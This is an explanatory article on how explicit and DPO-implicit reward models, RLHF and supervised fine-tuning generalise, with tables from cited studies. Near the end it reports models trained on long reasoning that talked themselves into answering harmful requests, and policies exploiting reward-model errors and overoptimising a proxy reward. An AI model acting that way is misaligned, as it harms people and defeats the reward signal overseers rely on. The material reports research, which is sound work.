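A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. By the last token of an answer y to a prompt x, the network has computed a long list of numbers, h(x, y), that represents the text. An explicit reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. With u for the list of weights, this *linear head* computes

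explicit reward = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that sometimes made the mathematics solvers worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, starts from the usual aim of training on a reward r. The policy π should earn a high reward without moving far from a *reference policy* π_ref, normally the same model before this training. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away, so training maximises the average of

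r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over the answers that π writes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation in three steps:

1. The best policy for a given reward has a known formula, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).
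3. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss.

What remains is

implicit reward = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy then writes A 65% of the time and B 35%. The implicit rewards are 0.5 · log(0.65/0.2) = 0.59 for A and 0.5 · log(0.35/0.8) = −0.41 for B, which differ by 1, as the true rewards do. An answer therefore gets a high implicit reward if training made it more likely, even if it is still rare.

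In theory, the two kinds of reward model can express the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward.

### Five unfamiliar datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, built both kinds of judge from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each judge on one of three preference datasets and tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets, which included chat, summaries and answers to questions. The next table averages their published accuracies over the nine combinations of language model and training dataset.

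| | Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar datasets | Points lost | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% | 10 | 0.61 |
| Implicit reward model | 76.7% | 63.5% | 13 | 0.51 |

The implicit and explicit models were equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at most. The difference was consistent, since the explicit model was more accurate in 95% of these comparisons. But the explicit model itself lost 10 points on unfamiliar data, which is much more than the gap between the two models.

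Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test, the models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests.

However, the explicit models made one pass through the data, while the implicit models made two at a fifth of the learning rate. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the best accuracy on familiar data. This is a reasonable way to treat both fairly, but the different schedules may account for part of a 3-point gap.

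### The same answer in other words

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same schedule and checked that they fitted the training data equally well. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of judges learned from 2,000 pairs of chat answers and the other from 1,000 pairs of solutions to math problems. For the chat tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

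| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | The same answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
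| Mathematics | New solutions, RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Solutions from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

When chat answers were paraphrased or translated, the explicit model's average accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.5%, and the implicit model's fell from 64.6% to 60.2%. The explicit model stayed ahead, as it already was on new chat answers, but it lost about twice as many points and kept less of its accuracy above chance (65%, compared with 70%). The chat results therefore do not show that the explicit model degrades more slowly when the wording changes.

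The mathematics results are much clearer. When the solutions came from a different collection, the implicit model's accuracy dropped from near-perfect to chance, while the explicit model's did not fall. Still, an accuracy of 98.8% is surprisingly high for such small models, given how often judges missed errors in ProcessBench. The explicit model may have learned a stylistic difference between right and wrong solutions that happened to hold in both collections.

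The order reversed on new subjects. The chat-trained implicit models averaged 72.0% on mathematics and code, while the explicit ones averaged 62.1%. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the reversal to future work.

Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that this reversal depends on the training data. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the source of the 2,000 chat pairs. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code, the explicit version scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. After training on the smallest of their three datasets, the implicit version led 73.6% to 62.0%. The implicit model's advantage on new subjects may shrink as the preference data grow, although the datasets also differ in content.

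### Why "yes" can lower the score of "certainly"

Razin and colleagues trace the trouble with rewording to the way each training step spreads to other answers. In an explicit reward model, a step on one pair changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h(new answer) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

This calculation assumes that the representations h stay fixed. If the network represents "certainly" and "yes" similarly, raising the score of "yes" also raises the score of "certainly", even though the two words share no token.

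An implicit reward model scores probabilities, which must add up to one, as in the cloned chess policy. Suppose the chosen answer begins "In my view, the answer is" and ends with "yes", while the rejected answer begins "My judgement:" and ends with "no". Training makes "yes" more likely after the first opening, which takes probability from every other word there, including "certainly". It also makes "no" less likely after the second opening, and the freed probability goes to every other word there, including "nope". With invented probabilities and β = 1, the rewards are:

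| Opening | Last word | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In my view, the answer is | yes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| In my view, the answer is | certainly | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.92 |
| My judgement: | no | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| My judgement: | nope | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The policy now correctly ranks "yes" above "no", but it also ranks "nope" above "certainly" because it has learned to favor the word "yes" rather than agreement in general.

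One experiment produced this reversal almost completely. Using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, the researchers trained four small models to prefer answers ending in "yes" or "sure" over answers ending in "no" or "never". Both kinds of model ranked those answers perfectly on new prompts. When the researchers changed the answers to ones such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, far below chance.

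Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with fixed representations and one-token answers, an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains. An explicit model can do better if the representations place similar meanings close together. The effect also appeared in their experiments, which trained the whole network and used longer answers, so it does not depend on those simplifications.

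They also tested two other possible causes. The implicit reward uses the representations at every token instead of only the last one, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. Changing either feature in an 8-billion-parameter model left the pattern intact. A judge that answers "Yes" or "No", like the one in *Generative Verifiers*, behaved much like the explicit model. After chat training, the judge scored 66.6% on the reworded answers and 61.6% on the new subjects. So the implicit model's weakness on reworded answers comes from using the answer's probability as its score, not from producing text.

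### A detour that should gain nothing

A difference in ranking accuracy matters most if it affects the final policy's output. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why training through a separate reward model usually produces a better policy than DPO, even when both start from the same preferences.

In principle, training a reward model first should not produce a better policy than training directly on the recorded pairs. The reward model learns about the preferences only from those pairs, so its labels for new answers contain no human judgement that was not already in the pairs or the original language model. By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward models and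 the policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* still found a clear difference in its experiments, which trained Pythia language models with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts. *Offline DPO* used the recorded preferences. In *online DPO*, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The two versions had the same loss and settings. GPT-4o then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The table uses the win rates from the paper's revised version.

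| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes. The online version used more computation, because it also had to generate and score 25 summaries per post. But it used no new human judgements, so the result still needs an explanation.

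### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues went through several explanations that they and others had proposed, and argue that none of these four is enough:

- *The policy's own summaries are worth more than recorded ones.* The reward model labels them using what it learned from the recorded pairs, so they add no information about what people prefer. This is an argument from theory, not an experimental result.
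- *Online training controls the distance from the reference policy better.* Both versions used the same penalty, and earlier work had found that a more accurate penalty narrows the gap without closing it. The researchers accept this as a contributing factor.
- *Extra examples make the search for a good policy easier.* Adding more posts nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%.
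- *Reward models make better use of varied data.* The researchers built a narrower dataset in which one policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still raised the win rate of the offline policy from 56.8% to 65.2%.

A fifth explanation, and the one this comparison is about, is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues did not reject it. They compared an explicit model, an implicit model without a reference policy, and the usual DPO version. On new pairs from the familiar dataset, the explicit model was the most accurate and the DPO version the least. The order was the same when each model chose the best of many summaries from policies that had not produced the recorded pairs. The models that did better on unfamiliar answers thus also did better on familiar ones, and the researchers still had to explain the difference on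 familiar ones.

### Is a good summary easier to recognise than to write?

Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that checking a solution can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, checking a finished route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, the same preferences may be enough to train a model that checks routes but not one that finds them.

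Training through a reward model would then work in two stages. The first finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second looks for a policy that scores well under it, so the search is limited to policies that are best under some simple reward model. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the recorded pairs but don't correspond to any simple idea of quality.

DPO's implicit reward still has this difficulty, although it can also be used as a judge. To choose the next token well, a policy must account for how good the best continuation will be, so the scores behind its token probabilities act as action values, not rewards. Action values are easy to convert into a policy, but computing them from a reward requires planning, which is hard. Learning action values from preferences therefore amounts to learning the policy.

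The hypothesis has some direct support. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among the summaries of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models did not noticeably help smaller policies, but larger policies wrote better summaries. This suggests that judging these summaries takes a simpler network than writing them.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to make the gap disappear in two tests. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. Online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy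 it out. Online DPO changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could predict them too. ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches, so a judge that relies on particular words loses little under that metric, and the mechanism Razin and colleagues describe would also remove the explicit model's advantage. Two-word summaries give the reward model less variety to choose from, so even an excellent judge may add little. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited preference data. When the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their dataset, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points, which neither confirms nor refutes that prediction.

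### Recognising a tour without finding one

Razin and colleagues challenge the idea that an implicit reward model ranks badly because it must also learn to generate. They prove that a policy can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of its right answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ and β are both 0.01, that factor is about 2.7, so a policy that solves a problem once in a million attempts could learn to rank every answer correctly and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a million.

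They tested this with *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points, and the model learned from 1,000 pairs of a valid and an invalid trip. On new networks, the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%. Yet the implicit model wrote no valid trips, even for the networks in its training data.

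This refutes the claim that a policy must learn to generate before it can judge. It is also evidence against the broader claim that implicit judges need more data whenever generation is harder, because the implicit model did slightly better here with the same 1,000 pairs.

However, the task may suit implicit models unusually well. Every answer already lists each point once, so the judge only has to check whether each step follows an existing link. A policy can do that token by token without planning ahead. It is harder to check that way whether a summary leaves out the main idea. The answers also use the same ten numbers in training and testing, so the experiment includes none of the rewording that harms implicit models elsewhere.

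The two groups also measure different things. Razin and colleagues explain differences in ranking accuracy, and they accept that a generation-verification gap may contribute to differences in what the trained policies write. Swamy and colleagues mainly explain the differences in writing, but they extend their hypothesis to the lower ranking accuracy of implicit models. The challenge applies to that extension. The experiment with "yes" and "certainly" shows that reliance on particular words can ruin an implicit model's judgments, but it doesn't show how much this reliance contributes to the 6-point difference between summary writers. A useful test would run the online and offline versions on preferences in which each answer appears in several paraphrases. The paraphrases should shrink the difference if it comes from reliance on particular words, but not if it comes from a generation-verification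 gap.

### A DPO policy is not an imitator

These experiments match the data, network and loss more closely than any of the comparisons in robotics or chess, but neither of the models they compare is a behaviour-cloned policy. Unlike cloning, DPO also learns from rejected answers, and it may make the chosen answer less likely. If the chosen answer's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected answer's drops from 0.10 to 0.01, the DPO loss falls but the cloning loss on the chosen answer rises. An implicit reward model's failure on paraphrases is therefore evidence about DPO, and a policy trained only on good examples might behave differently.

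Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to what a policy writes. The model that could rank round trips correctly could not produce one. The model that ranked "nope" above "certainly" could still answer "yes" whenever that was correct, because the task didn't require it to write the paraphrases.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a better reward model leads to better answers. They started with a 2-billion-parameter DPO policy and trained it further on new prompts, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to choose the best and worst of eight answers. They then scored the policies on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. The starting policy won 10.1% of the comparisons. After two rounds of training, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. A DPO policy wrote the answers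 in both cases, so the difference measures how useful each reward model was for training on unfamiliar prompts, not how well an implicit reward model writes.

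## Summaries and instructions: reward-trained against example-trained language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning for language models. Developers often follow it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the model writes answers, a learned reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the prompts change, the reward model may misjudge unfamiliar text, and the policy trained with it may write worse answers.

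### Translated posts and translated summaries

A reward model scores a prompt and an answer together, and either can be unfamiliar. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries and machine-translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table averages the results across the three languages.

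| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Retention above chance | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 1 | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.91 | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.70 | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.65 | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by more than three times as many points as translating the posts. When the researchers randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words, accuracy again fell further for changes to the summaries than for changes to the posts. Even completely random posts lowered accuracy less than they expected, and they conclude that the reward model is fairly insensitive to the prompt.

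The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because both summaries belong to the same post, so anything an unusual post adds equally to both scores cancels out. A reward model may also be able to pick the better summary by fluency alone, but one that hardly uses the post would be poor at detecting a fluent summary that gets the post wrong. The translation program may also have caused part of the drop by blurring the differences between good and bad summaries.

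A judge is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 73% of the cases where its scores imply 73% confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of judgements with similar confidence. If the reward model was overconfident throughout, the table implies an average confidence of about 87% on English text and 86% on translated summaries of English posts. Its confidence would then have barely changed while its accuracy fell by almost 7 points.

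Heavy scrambling of the summaries eventually lowered the reward model's confidence too, and its calibration became better than on ordinary text. Good calibration doesn't make the model useful, since guessing with 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated. The scores are most misleading on text that is only somewhat unfamiliar.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text using −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂), which is high when both scores, r₁ and r₂, are low. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar example, the unfamiliar one had the higher value 73% of the time for translated summaries and 63% for translated posts, compared with 50% for guessing.

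### The same content, rewritten

*reWordBench* (2025) tests many reward models on a wider range of changes. It transforms examples from RewardBench in 28 ways, most of which should not affect which answer is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes some of these transformations, including paraphrasing the text, translating it into another language and back, and converting it to speech and back.

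Accuracy fell substantially across reward models and transformations. The drops were usually largest for changes designed to mislead, which often pushed accuracy below chance. These reward models must have relied on features that the rewriting made misleading, because they did worse than guessing. Everyday changes also caused large drops, although some, such as speech recognition errors, may alter the meaning.

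The most accurate reward model on the original examples was not always the most accurate on the rewritten ones. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust to the other transformations too. Both papers date from the first half of 2025 and do not cover the newest reward models.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

A reward model's errors matter less if the policy trained with it still writes good answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) provided early evidence that it can in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles without further training. People rated the summaries on a seven-point scale.

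On news articles, the models trained with human feedback clearly beat those trained only to copy Reddit summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model had not trained on news, but it did almost as well as a model of the same size trained to imitate news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. The comparison doesn't show which method lost more quality in going from Reddit to news, because that also depends on how well each did on Reddit.

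Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured performance before and after that move. They built three systems from the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA: an SFT model, a system that used a reward model to choose the best of 16 SFT summaries, and an RLHF policy that started from the SFT model. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one.

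Best-of-16 won most often on both Reddit posts and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three won less often on news, by similar numbers of percentage points. The reward-based systems, best-of-16 and RLHF, started higher, so they degraded more slowly when measured by the share of their win rate they kept, but not when measured by points lost.

Kirk and colleagues published these main win rates as bar charts. They printed exact figures only for a small check of GPT-4 against human raters, with 25 posts and 25 articles:

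| System | Rated by | Reddit | News | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 0.60 |
| SFT | GPT-4 | 40% | 8% | 0.20 |
| RLHF | People | 48% | 30% | 0.63 |
| SFT | People | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |

SFT kept far less of its performance according to GPT-4's ratings, but more according to the human ratings. The gap between 24% and 8% on news comes from just four summaries, so the check can't settle the question. It does show that the choice of rater can change which method appears to keep more of its performance.

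The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6% on news summaries, a retention above chance of 0.84. Human raters agree less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for Reddit), so the pairs may have been harder to judge. Kirk and colleagues argue that the reward model may not have really degraded, and that the drop in best-of-16 came entirely from the SFT model that wrote the candidates. They reason that if both models had become worse, best-of-16 should have lost more points than SFT.

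That reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, and the measured accuracy is better evidence. A judge can add more points when the writer is weaker, as in the mathematics experiments, so a slightly worse judge could have produced the same gap.

### Instructions with several steps

The second task in the study was following instructions, such as sorting a list of emotions. Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a project that had trained SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA on machine-written instructions. They tested the models on new instructions of the same kind, on AlpacaEval's more varied collection, and on instructions with several linked steps, such as summarizing the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance.

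RLHF beat both best-of-16 and SFT on all three sets. On AlpacaEval, all three systems' scores against the reference answers fell by about the same number of points. But in direct comparisons with SFT, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 were about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar set. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF's score fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift, though a single difficult test set is weak evidence for a trend.

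These policies were not trained on the new prompts, unlike the robots that trained on a learned reward in a new setting, so the RLHF policy's better performance on multi-step instructions must come from its earlier training. That training included SFT and a large set of human comparisons, while the SFT model had only the examples. The experiments therefore compare imitation alone with imitation followed by reward training on additional human data.

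Further experiments used five sizes of OPT, an older family of language models. The researchers split the Reddit data by length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. SFT performed clearly worse on longer posts, but its performance barely dropped on the other two splits. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, using a reward model to choose the best of many samples worked better than RLHF, which worked better than SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar posts. Below 350 million parameters, choosing samples this way gave no improvement over SFT. The reward models with 125 and 350 million parameters ranked pairs no better than chance.

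The OPT experiments used another learned reward model as the evaluator, trained on the full dataset, including the kinds of post missing from the other models' training data. It may still reward some of the same features as the reward models under test, which would favour the systems built on them.

### Sixteen nearly identical summaries

RLHF made the models' answers much less varied. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post and measured how much the summaries differed. One score counts distinct word sequences, and the other is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning. The table gives both scores for the largest OPT models, and higher numbers mean more variety.

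| | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Same post, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same post, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Different posts, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Different posts, meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. Smaller OPT models and LLaMA did lose some variety between posts. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the SFT model reduced both quality and variety among summaries of the same post.

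This loss of diversity matters under distribution shift because a second judge can only help if the candidate answers differ. If an RLHF model's usual answer to a strange prompt is wrong, drawing 15 more will probably repeat the mistake. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that SFT may be preferable when a system will choose among many samples.

### New rules for a card game

A later dispute concerns the stronger claim that SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning generalises. It began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They gave some SFT to a Llama model that could read text and images, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

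In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", but the test required "left" and "right". Further tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

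| Change after training | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for direction words give single-step accuracy. In every row, more SFT made the model worse under the new conditions and reinforcement learning made it better. The gains on new card values were small, however, and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback. Reinforcement learning added 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one.

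Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first. Without it, the base model wrote such long and disorganised answers that training never got started. Reinforcement learning could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

Chu and colleagues used a program to check the answers, so the reward was always correct. A learned reward model would also have had to generalise to the new rule. If it had been trained only on examples where kings count as 10, it might reject a correct formula that counts a king as 13. The experiment shows that imitation can fail badly when a rule changes, but it provides no evidence about how well a learned reward model would handle the change. The same is true of most of the work that followed.

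### Models that ignored the instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the collapse using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their SFT models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt renamed these moves 1 to 4, success dropped to zero.

The researchers then built a fake version of the test in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, almost as many as in the ordinary game. The model could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the instructions, because they had been identical in every training example.

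Varying the instructions removed this shortcut. In each new training example, the four moves had random names, which were listed in the prompt. Separately, the researchers added worked reasoning to the answers. The next table shows the Qwen model's success in Sokoban.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves named 1 to 4 | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
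| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 36% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves, but the model needed worked reasoning for harder puzzles. In the card game, combining the two reached 89% on the card values Chu and colleagues had used as their test, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. The one clear exception was with five cards instead of four, where a Llama model solved 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after the improved SFT.

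Two details weaken this evidence for imitation. The worked reasoning came from a larger Qwen model trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. The SFT model therefore copied behaviour that a reward had already shaped. In Sokoban, the reward was for choosing the same move as the expert, so even the reinforcement learning there was partly imitation. The results still refute the idea that copying examples must lead to memorising them.

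### How many answers each method sees

The amount of data may also have been unequal. In reinforcement learning, a model often writes several answers to each question, while SFT datasets may contain only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question, about 15,000 in total, did not do as well.

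They then increased the SFT data to match the amount used in reinforcement learning. SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, performed almost as well. Adding 98,000 *incorrect* answers closed the gap, perhaps because many contained some correct steps. The best mixture, with 90% of answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, did better than reinforcement learning.

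So part of the apparent advantage of rewards came from more practice, as in the robot-arm experiment. But Hou and colleagues used a reward-trained model to write most of the best examples, so someone with only a few human demonstrations could not use this method.

The choice of examples can also affect later reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), models first trained on either varied or similar worked solutions, then went through the same reinforcement learning. On types of task absent from those solutions, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for an OLMo model trained on varied solutions than for one trained on similar ones.

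### When copying worked solutions transfers

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked when SFT on mathematics improves other skills. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 examples of three kinds. Two sets had the same mathematics questions, one with long worked reasoning and the other with short human solutions of uneven quality. The third had long reasoning about Countdown, a simple number game.

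| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, short solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The short solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, while the reasoning about a number game helped even with science questions. Because the game contains no science, the researchers think habits such as checking a result and abandoning a failed approach carried over.

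Training length also mattered. After one pass through the long mathematics reasoning, the model had gained little outside mathematics and had become worse at following instructions. On several tests, scores dipped early and recovered over eight passes, so researchers who stopped early could have concluded that SFT does not generalise. With the same data and schedule, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing on any test and tended to produce long answers without the useful habits.

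Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each question against one another. With the same questions and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general skills were mixed. The two methods used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to how researchers set the reward, so these results don't show that SFT is better in general.

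Training on the long reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, much more so than training on the same mathematics answers without the reasoning. In 67% of responses to harmful requests, up from 6% before training, the models justified answering to themselves, for example by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their own refusal as one.

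## Optimising against a fixed reward model

Training a policy against a reward model also exposes the reward model to unfamiliar material, as new card rules and translated posts do. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reinforcement learning then made the policy exploit this pattern until training collapsed. As a policy exploits such errors, the reward model has to score more and more of the kind of text it scores least accurately.

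### A large judge in place of people

To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of far more answers than people can rate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

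The language model had first been fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues set the average gold score of this imitation policy to zero. The gold score therefore measures what the reward model adds to the imitation policy. A negative score means the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the new policy π with the starting policy:

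KL = average of log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)), over the answers y that π writes

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is zero when the two are identical, and grows as the new policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the old one. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### How the true score rises and falls

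Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows a simple curve for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8, zero at d = 10, where the optimised policy is no better than the imitator, and −2.4 at d = 12. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who sees only that score can't detect the decline.

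These constants are illustrative. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its constants are not comparable with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher.

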